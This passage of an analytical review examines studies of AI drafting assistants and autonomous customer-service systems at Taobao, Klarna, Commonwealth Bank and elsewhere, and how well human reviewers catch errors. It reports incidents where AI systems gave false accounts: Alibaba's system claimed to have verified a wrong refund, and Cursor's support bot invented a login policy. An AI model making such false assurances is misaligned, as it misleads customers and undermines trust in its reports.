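The meal company's results also suggest that newer agents benefit more. The researchers estimate that a new agent would reply about 70 percent faster with the assistant, and that having it was worth nearly five months of experience. The 70 percent figure describes a hypothetical agent, so it depends on how well their model fits people who are just starting the job. When they instead split agents at 190 days of experience, customers' mood improved by 0.48 points with the newer agents and 0.29 with the others, though the 0.29 gain could be due to chance.

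Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped agents by past performance, using speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth solved 36 percent more problems an hour with the assistant, while the highest fifth did not improve. Like experienced agents, the highest fifth solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The researchers say the assistant's suggestions may distract good agents, or tempt them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

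### Did drafts make Taobao's best agents worse?

The published results from Taobao show a much larger gap. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. All the agents were fairly new, so the "highest" fifth contains the best-rated newcomers, not the company's most experienced staff. The table gives results for agents who had the assistant.

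| Group by earlier rating | Chats in which agents used a draft | Rating before | Rating during | Raw change | Published effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
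| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Drafts appear to help the weakest agents a great deal and harm the strongest, but luck would produce the same pattern through regression to the mean. Some agents end up in the lowest group because they happened to get many angry customers, and some reach the highest because theirs were easy to please. Over the next four weeks their luck evens out, so the lowest group rises and the highest falls even if nobody works differently.

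Luck could matter a lot here. Customers gave about 217,000 ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, or about 37 per agent. Individual ratings varied so widely that an average of 37 typically differs from an agent's true level by about 0.3 points, and the difference would be larger for agents with fewer ratings.

Comparing agents with the control group could remove the effect of luck, because the control group's best agents had also been lucky and their ratings should fall too. If the highest fifth fell by 0.16 points both with and without the assistant, the assistant did no harm. The researchers write that random assignment compares top agents with other top agents, but their published model does not seem to do this. It allows for each agent's average and for daily changes across all agents, but lists no term for how each fifth would have changed without the assistant. The researchers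 also give before-and-after ratings for each fifth only for agents who had the assistant. The published effects closely follow those agents' raw changes, as the last two columns of the table show.

The estimates for use are even harder to believe, because they imply larger changes in ratings than two suggested lines at the start of a chat are likely to produce. By these estimates, if agents in the lowest fifth used a draft in every chat, their average rating would rise by 2.14 points to about 4.3, well above the highest fifth's current 4.01. The highest fifth's average would fall by 1.51 points to about 2.5, close to the lowest fifth's current average.

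The group estimates therefore don't rule out regression to the mean. A company should not take drafts away from its best agents based on these estimates, or expect a gain of 0.8 points among its weakest. The results for all agents together do not have this problem, because luck affects the agents with and without the assistant equally. Alibaba has the control agents' ratings, so the researchers could resolve this by comparing each fifth of the agents who had drafts with the same fifth of those who did not.

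Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data for regression to the mean. They measured skill over three months, which reduces the effect of luck, and found that both weak and strong agents solved more problems per hour after the company introduced the assistant. But their test did not cover the share of problems solved or customer satisfaction, where the best agents' losses appeared. Grouping agents by experience avoids regression to the mean, because luck does not affect how long someone has been in the job. The small losses among the software company's most experienced agents are therefore better evidence of harm than the larger losses at Taobao.

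### Attention or overreliance?

The Taobao researchers have other evidence that the best agents worked differently with drafts. They suspect that drafts disrupted how these agents moved between several customers at once. They estimate that using drafts in every chat would increase the time top agents spend away in other chats by about 24 percent. The increase came after the opening stage, when the agent was carrying out the solution and confirming it. Replies also slowed in those stages, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Half of the agents' switches led to the opening stage of another chat.

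An agent who saves a few seconds at the start of one chat might use them to open another, leaving the first customer waiting. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The overall increase in time away met only a loose standard of statistical significance. Agents in the other groups also switched to chats in their opening stages about half the time or more, so this pattern is not unique to the top agents. Luck in ratings should affect these measures less than it affects the ratings themselves, but the estimates again show no comparison with top agents who had no drafts.

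The researchers give several reasons to doubt that the best agents simply relied too much on bad drafts. Top agents used drafts less than half as often as the weakest. They took 6.4 seconds on average to accept or reject one, against 7.7 seconds for the weakest, so they did not lose time to extra checking. They were also somewhat choosier when a draft was wrong about the problem. They used 19.7 percent of drafts that named the same kind of problem the agent recorded at the end of the chat, and 15.5 percent of the others.

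Agents who rarely use drafts can still rely too heavily on the few they do use. The gap between 19.7 and 15.5 percent is also small. Among the weakest agents the figures were 40.4 and 37.0 percent, so these agents were almost as likely to use a draft that seemed to be about the wrong problem as one about the right problem. The comparison is rough, because the researchers identified each draft's topic from keywords and usually counted general phrases such as "How may I help you?" as mismatches. A draft about the right problem can also contain a false promise. Agents did not accept every draft, but these figures are little evidence of whether they refused the right ones.

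### How agents feel about the drafts

At the meal company, Zhang and Narayandas also asked agents to rate their happiness on a seven-point scale at the end of each working day. Agents who worked only in chat, where the assistant was available, became happier. Those who also answered phone calls or emails without it felt worse on the days when they had to do without the assistant. Before the two groups were separated, the assistant had at first appeared to make agents less happy.

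The researchers think these agents had got used to the help and then missed it. Their interviews with agents support this, although the company did not randomly assign agents to channels. Companies that introduce drafts in chat first, as this one did, may therefore see morale fall among phone staff.

The assistant seemed to relieve stress, but it may also have made the work less satisfying. Agents who had it were more likely to report a neutral or good mood than a bad one, but among those in a good mood, fewer said they were "very happy". In interviews, agents said they found solving customers' problems rewarding, and the researchers suspect that clicking on suggestions gave them less of that feeling. An agent who no longer thinks of a reply as their own may also check it less carefully, but the study did not test this.

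New agents' mood improved the most. The researchers estimated that agents without the assistant needed more than a year of experience to feel as happy as new agents who had the assistant. This fits the results from the software company, where fewer agents quit after the assistant arrived, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. Customers there also became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, which would make the job more pleasant whatever agents thought of the suggestions.

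In a survey after the Taobao experiment, 62 percent of the highest-ranked agents said that the drafts helped their work, compared with 71 percent of the lowest-ranked. About half of the highest-ranked agents who added a comment were worried about accuracy.

### The value of the human check

All three studies compare agents who had drafts with agents who had none, so their results reflect both the quality of the drafts and the agents' judgement in deciding whether to send them. The studies don't show what a company would lose if it sent the drafts without human review.

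On Taobao, about 62 of every 100 customers did not come back within three days, whether or not agents had drafts. This result doesn't show whether the agents' checking helped, because that depends on how many customers would have stayed away if the software had sent every draft by itself. If only 50 in every 100 had stayed away, the agents' judgement would account for the other 12. If 62 had still stayed away, their checking would have added nothing by this measure.

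To tell them apart, a company would need a third group of customers who received the drafts without any human review. Alibaba's later autonomous system comes closer to this, but a worker still watches each chat.

Agents' refusals don't show whether customers were better served, because when an agent ignores a draft and writes a reply, nobody finds out how the customer would have responded to the draft. The logs also record a draft as unused whether the agent read it and found a mistake or never looked at it.

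Ratings and repeat contact are also poor at detecting errors. A customer who is wrongly promised a £40 credit by 14 June may give the chat five stars and will not complain until the credit fails to arrive. If the complaint comes more than three days after the chat, Taobao's measure would not count it.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and often write whole replies instead of an opening line or two. They may save agents more time and make fewer mistakes, but each draft contains more statements to check. A company could measure what its reviewers add by sending a random share of drafts without review and the rest after an agent has checked them, then comparing customers' responses and the number of false statements that reached them. It could start with messages that can do little harm, such as delivery updates.

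## What happens when the machine replies first and a person steps in later?

In an August 2024 test on Taobao, Alibaba let an autonomous system answer some customers while agents stood by to take over. These chats were shorter, but customers gave them clearly lower ratings. When a request was beyond the system, agents who took over usually put things right. They did much worse when the customer was already frustrated, though the reasons are less certain than the researchers suggest.

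### How the experiment worked

Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats that 647 agents handled or supervised in August. For the first two weeks, people answered every chat. From 15 to 31 August, the company had 302 randomly chosen agents work with the system, while the other 345 continued without it. The agents were remote gig workers who had been in the job for about a year on average.

Eligible chats, those the system was allowed to answer, made up 5.8 percent of the total, and more than half were about payments. The system asked the customer for details and proposed a solution from the decision trees agents follow. The agent supervising each chat was also answering other customers.

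Four in five takeovers began with an alarm from one of two algorithms, and agents started the rest themselves. One algorithm looked for wording that suggested frustration, and the other for requests that had strayed from the standard problems. Neither checked whether the system's answers were true.

In one chat from the study, a customer who had paid 653 for an order was refunded only 598. The system apologised, then wrote that it had verified the refund and found no problem. An agent took over, saw that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest. The customer was delighted, but had already read the wrong answer, which an agent could have stopped if they had reviewed it before it was sent.

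### Shorter chats, lower ratings

Eligible chats became about 15.5 percent shorter (16.8 percent on the researchers' logarithmic scale), and their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

It is less clear whether the system solved fewer problems. Alibaba measured this by counting repeat contact within seven days, which followed 43 percent of all chats in the experiment. For eligible chats, repeat contact rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the estimate was almost the same, at 2.5 points, but was unlikely to be due to chance. The main result is therefore weak evidence that customers got their problems solved as often as before.

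People still answered all the other chats, and agents who had the system did slightly better at them. These chats became 1.8 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. The researchers think the system reduced agents' workload, so they could pay more attention to the remaining customers. Agents did spend less time away from each of these chats, but only by six seconds.

Pay could also explain the improvement. The quality coefficient apparently applied only to chats that agents handled alone, so an agent with several chats open had a reason to favour the customers in those chats.

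Across all chats, length fell by about 3 percent, and neither ratings nor repeat contact changed measurably. The system took part in too few conversations to affect the averages much. Even in the chats it started, agents handled about 40 percent of the exchanges.

### What happened after each kind of takeover

To see when stepping in helped, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar one that an agent in the control group had handled from the start. They matched on the kind of problem, the customer's history and the agent's earlier results. They also had a language model score how annoyed and urgent the customer's first message sounded. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches, with lengths converted from a log scale to percentages.

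| Takeover | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: the request was beyond the system | 44% | +21% | +0.4 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Emotional: the algorithm detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Started by the agent | 12% | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| None | 35% | −48% | −0.6 (could be chance) | −0.86 |

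After a technical takeover, customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, but their chats had taken longer. The system may not be responsible for all of the extra time. The algorithm raised the alarm for these takeovers when a customer's request changed, and a customer who brings up a second problem would probably need a longer chat with a person too.

Chats that nobody took over seem to account for about two thirds of the total loss in satisfaction, and emotional takeovers for about a fifth. These estimates come from multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of the chats. The emotional takeovers have attracted the most attention because they went worst, but they were fairly rare.

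Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem when no person stepped in, and their chats took about half as long. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the system communicated. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the system's style. Some customers may also have rated the chat lower because they guessed they were talking to a machine.

These chats had also gone smoothly enough that neither an algorithm nor an agent stepped in, which should have raised their ratings, yet they scored 0.86 points lower than their matches. An alarm for frustration will miss quietly dissatisfied customers, so a company can't assume that a chat without a takeover went well.

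### Did agents give up on frustrated customers?

Wang and colleagues argue that the emotional takeovers came too late. Frustration had built up while the system kept trying, and agents then put in less effort because they thought the conversation was beyond saving. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, links this to learned helplessness, a passive state that sets in when people believe their actions make no difference.

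The researchers measured what agents did after they took over. A language model scored the content of the agents' messages, and its scores agreed closely with those of two trained people on a sample of 500 chats.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Started by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the agent | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average wait for a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
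| Agent's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Chats in which the agent was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The largest gap in the table, in the agent's share of the exchanges, is weak evidence of how hard agents worked, because an agent who joins later has a smaller share regardless of effort. The averages imply that the system had about seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional takeover and about three before a technical one. After taking over, agents averaged 5.1 exchanges with the frustrated customers and 5.5 with the others.

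The remaining differences are mostly small. Agents sent frustrated customers about one fewer message, and these customers waited a second longer than those in technical takeovers, which could be chance. The best evidence that agents tried less hard is that they were less proactive, explaining or following up without being asked in 44 percent of these chats instead of 58 percent. The lower scores for seeking information are harder to interpret because, after seven exchanges, the customer may already have given the order number and described the problem, and asking again would only annoy them further.

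Empathy hardly differed, although an agent can keep using sympathetic phrases without trying to solve the problem. The researchers also did not measure how agents treated customers who had become equally frustrated with a person. If agents write less to every angry customer, then the customer's anger discouraged them rather than the machine's failed attempts.

### Other explanations for the poor results

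The matching has a similar weakness. It pairs chats that began alike, but the algorithm picked out the emotional takeovers based on how the chats were going. Suppose 9 in every 100 customers become annoyed whether a person or the system answers. The 9 annoyed with the system would compare badly with 9 ordinary customers of a human agent, even if the system had done no harm.

Some of the frustration probably came from the system. The first messages in these chats sounded no angrier than those in the technical takeovers, so customers seem to have grown frustrated during the conversation. But customers also grow frustrated in some chats with people, and the comparison needs to allow for that. Alibaba has the transcripts, so the researchers could run the same frustration alarm on the control group's chats and compare the customers who set it off in the two groups.

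The case for stepping in early depends mainly on the takeovers that agents started themselves. These happened much earlier in the chat, when customers were less upset. Repeat contact was clearly lower than after emotional takeovers. Ratings also fell less, by 0.52 points instead of 0.93, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Agents also chose which chats to enter. They may have picked the customers they thought they could help, in which case the benefit of choosing well would look like a benefit of good timing. To test timing alone, a company could make its frustration alarm more sensitive in a random half of chats. If that whole half had fewer repeat contacts than the other half, the earlier timing would be the likely cause.

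Agents who took over an eligible chat received no quality bonus, so they earned the same whether they patiently tried to win back the customer or ended the chat quickly. Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether agents in the control group kept the bonus on eligible chats. If they did, pay could explain part of the gap in ratings between the two groups, but it is a weaker explanation if they lost the bonus too.

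Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the same pay rule applied to technical takeovers, where agents got normal ratings without a bonus. Pay may matter more when a customer is difficult, because the agent then needs a stronger reason to persist. Alibaba could test this by paying the bonus on a random share of takeovers. The experiment did not separate helplessness from a sensible response to pay, and a company would need to address the two differently.

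Wang and colleagues also discuss giving supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. But specialists would spend their days with customers the system had annoyed, and could lose touch with ordinary customer problems. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for them. The experiment tested only the mixed role, so it is unknown whether specialists would do better.

The system dates from 2024. Newer models can probably handle more requests and write more naturally, so the share of technical takeovers and the low ratings for chats without one may be out of date. How hard it is to win back an angry customer depends less on the model, although a better model should annoy fewer customers.

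### Companies that relied less on people

Alibaba gave the system to all its agents the day after the experiment ended. Other companies have gone further and cut jobs or let software answer most customers. Their experiences are harder to interpret because none published a comparison with a control group.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the usual example of a company that reversed a decision to automate customer service. According to the Tuck School of Business, Klarna replaced most of its customer service staff with software in 2024, found that the software struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations, then reduced its use and brought people back.

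Later figures don't fit a general retreat from automation. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of Klarna's chats. By early 2026, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had said in mid-2025 that people would provide VIP service while the software answered easy questions. Klarna also recruited some of its own customers as agents, who could log in when it needed them.

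Klarna said in its results for the end of 2025 that its headcount had fallen by 49 percent since late 2022, and partly credited AI for its higher productivity. That figure covers all employees, so it doesn't show how many customer service jobs disappeared or came back. In November 2026, the company began testing another assistant, which helps with shopping, bookings and returns, as EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* reports.

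Klarna therefore seems to have put people back where it thought they were most valuable and left routine work to software. This may be a good division of labour, but the number of agents whose work the assistant does measures only the volume of work it handles. That number includes wrong answers as well as right ones, and it rises further when customers have to come back.

**Commonwealth Bank of Australia** made a different mistake. In June 2025, it introduced a voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but union members said calls were rising, Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports. Managers offered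 overtime and told team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts*.

The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the decision. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the staff. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

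This shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not whether the bot gave callers bad answers. The bot may have worked as intended while calls rose for other reasons, or callers it failed to help may have phoned again. The public figures aren't detailed enough to tell which happened. Either way, a company that cuts staff as soon as software starts taking calls may have too few people left to step in.

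The bank still uses automation, and its newer platform handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message, according to IT Brief Australia. Software sends each request to an automated service that uses public information, to a more tightly controlled process for regulated matters, or to a human specialist for sensitive issues. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes plans to extend this to other parts of the bank. Sending sensitive requests to a person at the start avoids a late takeover, as long as the software can identify them from the customer's first words.

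Job cuts have continued. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union counted more than 1,000 that year, although the latest round, in September, was mainly in technology. The bank said more than 500 of those affected had moved to other roles there. In November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a two-day parliamentary inquiry into thousands of cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

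A false answer can escape notice, as happened with Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere. In April 2025, users found that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that someone who asked why got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. eWeek quotes the email as calling the limit of one device per subscription a "core security feature".

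The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders, then apologised on Reddit for the bot's incorrect answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. Air Canada's chatbot had earlier told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

Alibaba's two alarms, for frustration and a change of subject, might well have missed Cursor's mistake, because a customer could ask about the logouts calmly and the reply was on topic. By the time customers were angry, the false policy was public. An agent reviewing the email before it went out could have stopped it, but only if they knew the login rules or checked them. Email leaves time to check, and once one agent had spotted the error, the company could have corrected every later answer.

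A few reports of success are weak evidence for sending replies without review. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who once spent ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code and can now type a request instead. Shoppers at two of L'Oréal's brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can also track orders and get answers from the software. The 64 percent saving in handling time seems to come mainly from the tool for advisers.

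### What later intervention gains and gives up

The main benefit is that people don't have to read every message. On Taobao, the system finished about a third of eligible chats alone, in roughly half the usual time, and those customers did not come back more often. Having an agent approve each message would have saved less time. The system may save agents even more time than the shorter chats suggest, because they can answer other customers while it works.

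When the machine replies first, an agent who takes over must find out what it has already said, then correct any mistakes in front of a customer who may no longer believe the company. If the system has promised a £40 credit that nobody approved, the agent has to honour the promise or take it back, whereas an agent reviewing a draft could have deleted it before the customer saw it.

Reviewing messages before they were sent might also have prevented some of the low ratings in chats that nobody took over. An agent could have changed phrases that sounded mechanical, and the customer would have known a person was there. But if customers disliked something other than the style, such as the solution itself, approving the same text under a person's name would not have helped.

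No experiment has turned up that directly compares reviewing messages before they are sent with stepping in later. Alibaba's two experiments can't substitute for that comparison. Ni and colleagues found slightly higher ratings when agents had drafts, but they studied newer agents and all kinds of problems, while the autonomous system handled only standard ones. Also, the control group in the later experiment did not review drafts.

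Two newer studies examine autonomous systems but don't test what a human reviewer would add. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, registered three experiments that compare an autonomous system with human agents, with hired students playing the customers. Fang, Yuan and colleagues, in *When AI Decides*, describe a trial with nearly a million customers of an online shopping platform. Some were offered a partial refund, calculated by an autonomous system, and could keep the goods. The others had to return the goods for a full refund.

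Until someone runs a direct comparison, a company can still work out what the choice depends on. Suppose that 5 of every 100 replies contain a serious error, and that an agent needs 30 seconds to check each reply. Reviewing 100 replies before they are sent takes 50 minutes. If agents catch three of the five errors, two reach customers instead of five. That is probably worth 50 minutes if the errors are false promises of refunds, but not if they are slightly wrong delivery times. If hurried agents catch only one error, the review still takes 50 minutes, and four errors reach customers.

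## Do reviewers catch the errors in the drafts they approve?

In a 2025 simulation, doctors who checked drafted replies to patients missed about two thirds of the errors. No similar test of customer service agents was found, so the simulation gives the closest estimate of their catch rate, the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer corrects or refuses. Other experiments suggest that people put less effort into checking a machine's work when they believe the machine is reliable. There is less evidence that this makes the final result worse, but simple arithmetic shows when it would.

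### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The bias can lead people to accept something false from the machine or to overlook a problem that the machine missed. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how experts edit scientific texts, calls these errors of commission and errors of omission.

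Suppose a draft gives a refund period of 60 days when the limit is 30. An agent who sends it makes an error of commission. Now suppose a customer writes that a parcel came late and that the kettle inside gives off sparks, but the draft only apologises for the delay. An agent who sends that draft makes an error of omission, even though every sentence in it is true.

Complacency, a closely related problem, means watching a machine less carefully than the task requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on both problems and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Support agents often work like this. If an agent has three chats open, a customer whose chat has no draft gets nothing until the agent types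 a reply, but a customer whose chat has a draft gets a reply whether or not the agent checks it, so checking is the easiest task to skip.

Reliable software also gives people less reason to check. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, an agent who reads 50 a day and checks carefully will find two or three errors a day. If only 0.5 percent do, the agent will find about one every four days and may reasonably conclude that the drafts are fine.

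Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for attentive reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how people check machine output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites research showing that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the machine becomes more accurate. Higher pay doesn't remove the limit on how much a supervisor can check in a day.

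Errors may be harder to catch in text from a language model, because it reads well whether or not it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors catch errors in drafted replies. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor read 18 simulated patient messages and edited the machine-written draft reply to each before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

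Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

The 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6 percent of the four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five flagged the error in the reply about the sick child. The advice in that draft might have been sensible for a child with a stomach virus, so a doctor had to go back to the symptoms to see that it was for the wrong problem.

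Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. Doctors missed about two thirds of the errors overall, so they must have edited between about a fifth and a third of the erroneous drafts but sent them with the error still in place. In those cases the doctor had read at least part of the draft and found something to change.

The doctors nevertheless thought well of the drafts:

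| Statement about the drafts | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|
| They were helpful | 95% |
| They were trustworthy | 90% |
| They reduced mental workload | 80% |
| They were safe to use | 75% |
| They were accurate | 70% |

Eighteen doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 19 had sent at least one message with an error, so at least 17 did both. A company therefore can't find out how accurate its drafts are by asking the people who review them, because the errors they missed don't affect their answers. The overlap doesn't show that trust made the doctors careless. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no such errors, and a doctor who hadn't noticed the errors in the other four had little reason to distrust the drafts.

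Newer experiments show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies in which people checked the work of autonomous systems. Participants who saw a long display of the system's steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the system's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

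*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people supervising a program that writes code. They too felt confident while missing defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A support agent who rereads a draft for tone and grammar is making a general check, and would have to open the order to find out whether a promised refund is real.

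Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Their study can't test this, because it did not vary how many drafts were wrong. Errors were quite common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts (22 percent). If people miss more errors when errors are rare, doctors using a more accurate model could catch a smaller share of them than these doctors did. But no real patient was waiting for the reply, and doctors may take more care when one is.

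The study also seems to lack a comparison group that would show how much harm the drafts did. Neither PcMED Project nor Medical Economics mentions doctors who answered the same messages without drafts. A doctor writing from scratch would not have copied the misspelled medicine, but might still have relied on the old vaccination advice or suspected a stomach virus. If five of 20 doctors would have missed the child's illness without a draft, the draft would account for ten of the 15 misses, but if 15 would have missed it anyway, the draft made no difference. The results therefore show that doctors let many errors through when reviewing drafts, but not that they would have made fewer on their own.

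### How a draft changes what the reviewer writes

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, compared replies that doctors wrote unaided with GPT-4 drafts that they edited. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist checked them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted replies. In 2023, six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital each answered 26 of the questions in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same questions until they thought the drafts were fit to send.

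The doctors also judged the risk to a patient who received the unedited draft. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1 percent) and a risk of death in one. Two doctors assessed some of the same drafts, so these figures count assessments rather than drafts. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do. Chen and colleagues found that these errors were a more common source of harm than gaps in medical knowledge.

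Newer models have replaced the GPT-4 of 2023, so the 7.1 percent figure is probably out of date. The findings on how the doctors edited may hold up longer. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as advice on self-care. The edited replies differed clearly in content from the doctors' own, but showed no clear difference from the drafts.

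The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions on what to do if things got worse, but they less often told the patient to come in or said what the doctor would do next. Something similar could happen in a support centre. An agent writing from scratch might have said, "I've asked the warehouse to look for your parcel and I'll call you tomorrow." An agent who only tidies up a longer, more informative draft about why deliveries are sometimes late may forget to offer the search and the call.

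The drafts also made the doctors' replies more alike. Agreement about clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good if the drafts reminded doctors of useful advice they would otherwise have left out. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted GPT-4's assessment of the case instead of using its wording to express their own. If so, an error in the draft could appear in every doctor's reply.

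Chen and colleagues did not tell the doctors where the messages came from. If that included the drafts, the doctors may have stayed close to the text because it was already there, which psychologists call anchoring, rather than because they trusted a machine. A template or a colleague's draft might have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the dangerous drafts the doctors corrected, so the study does not give a catch rate. The doctors' own short replies may also have contained mistakes, so a reply that differed from them was not necessarily worse.

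### Does more accurate software make people careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when the machine is better. The study starts from a simple model in which a person can either work to find the right answer or save the effort and follow the machine. The person always does the work if the machine is useless and has no need to if it is perfect. In between, the person sometimes follows the machine when it is wrong. A more accurate machine can then make the joint result worse, because the person follows it more often.

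For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known. One group had software that was right about 85 percent of the time, another had software that was right about 75 percent of the time, a third had almost perfect predictions, and the fourth had no software. The recruiters knew how accurate their software was, practised with it, and could earn up to $20 extra for accurate decisions.

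The table combines the results for the group without software with the estimated effect of each kind of software on the last 32 applications.

| Software | Time per application | Right decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% accurate | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
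| Almost perfect | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the weaker software spent much longer on each application than those with the 85 percent software. But recruiters with the 85 percent software did not take measurably less time than those with no software, so "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading description. It is more accurate to say that the weaker software made people work harder.

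The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is much weaker. The difference between 75.4 and 74.4 percent could easily be due to chance. A gap appeared only on the scale that included the recruiters' confidence, where its statistical significance was borderline. A recruiter could also score lower on that scale by being less sure of a correct decision.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result for time. He also points out that the descriptions of the two kinds of software differed in more than the percentages. The software had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes in one description, and had performed "well" and made "some" in the other. This wording may have affected how hard people worked.

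Collins's more important objection is that the software that was 85 percent accurate would have done better without the recruiters. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have made about 85 right decisions in 100 instead of 74. They overrode its advice too often, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Distrust of machines can also lead to unnecessary changes. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* found that how much experts edited a text depended on what they were told about its origin. It also cites German experiments by Fiedler and Döpke, in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-written, even when the labels were false. An agent who dislikes machine-written text may therefore rewrite a good draft.

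The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also had less information than most support agents. They had to guess someone's mathematical ability from a CV, and without help they got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong. A support agent can look up whether a customer bought a coat 45 days ago. Removing people from the process might improve a prediction task like the recruiters' without improving customer messages.

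### How many wrong messages reach customers?

The share of messages that reach customers with an error depends on both the software and the reviewers. If *p* is the share of drafts that contain an error and *d* is the share of those drafts that reviewers catch, then *p*(1 − *d*) of the messages go out with an error.
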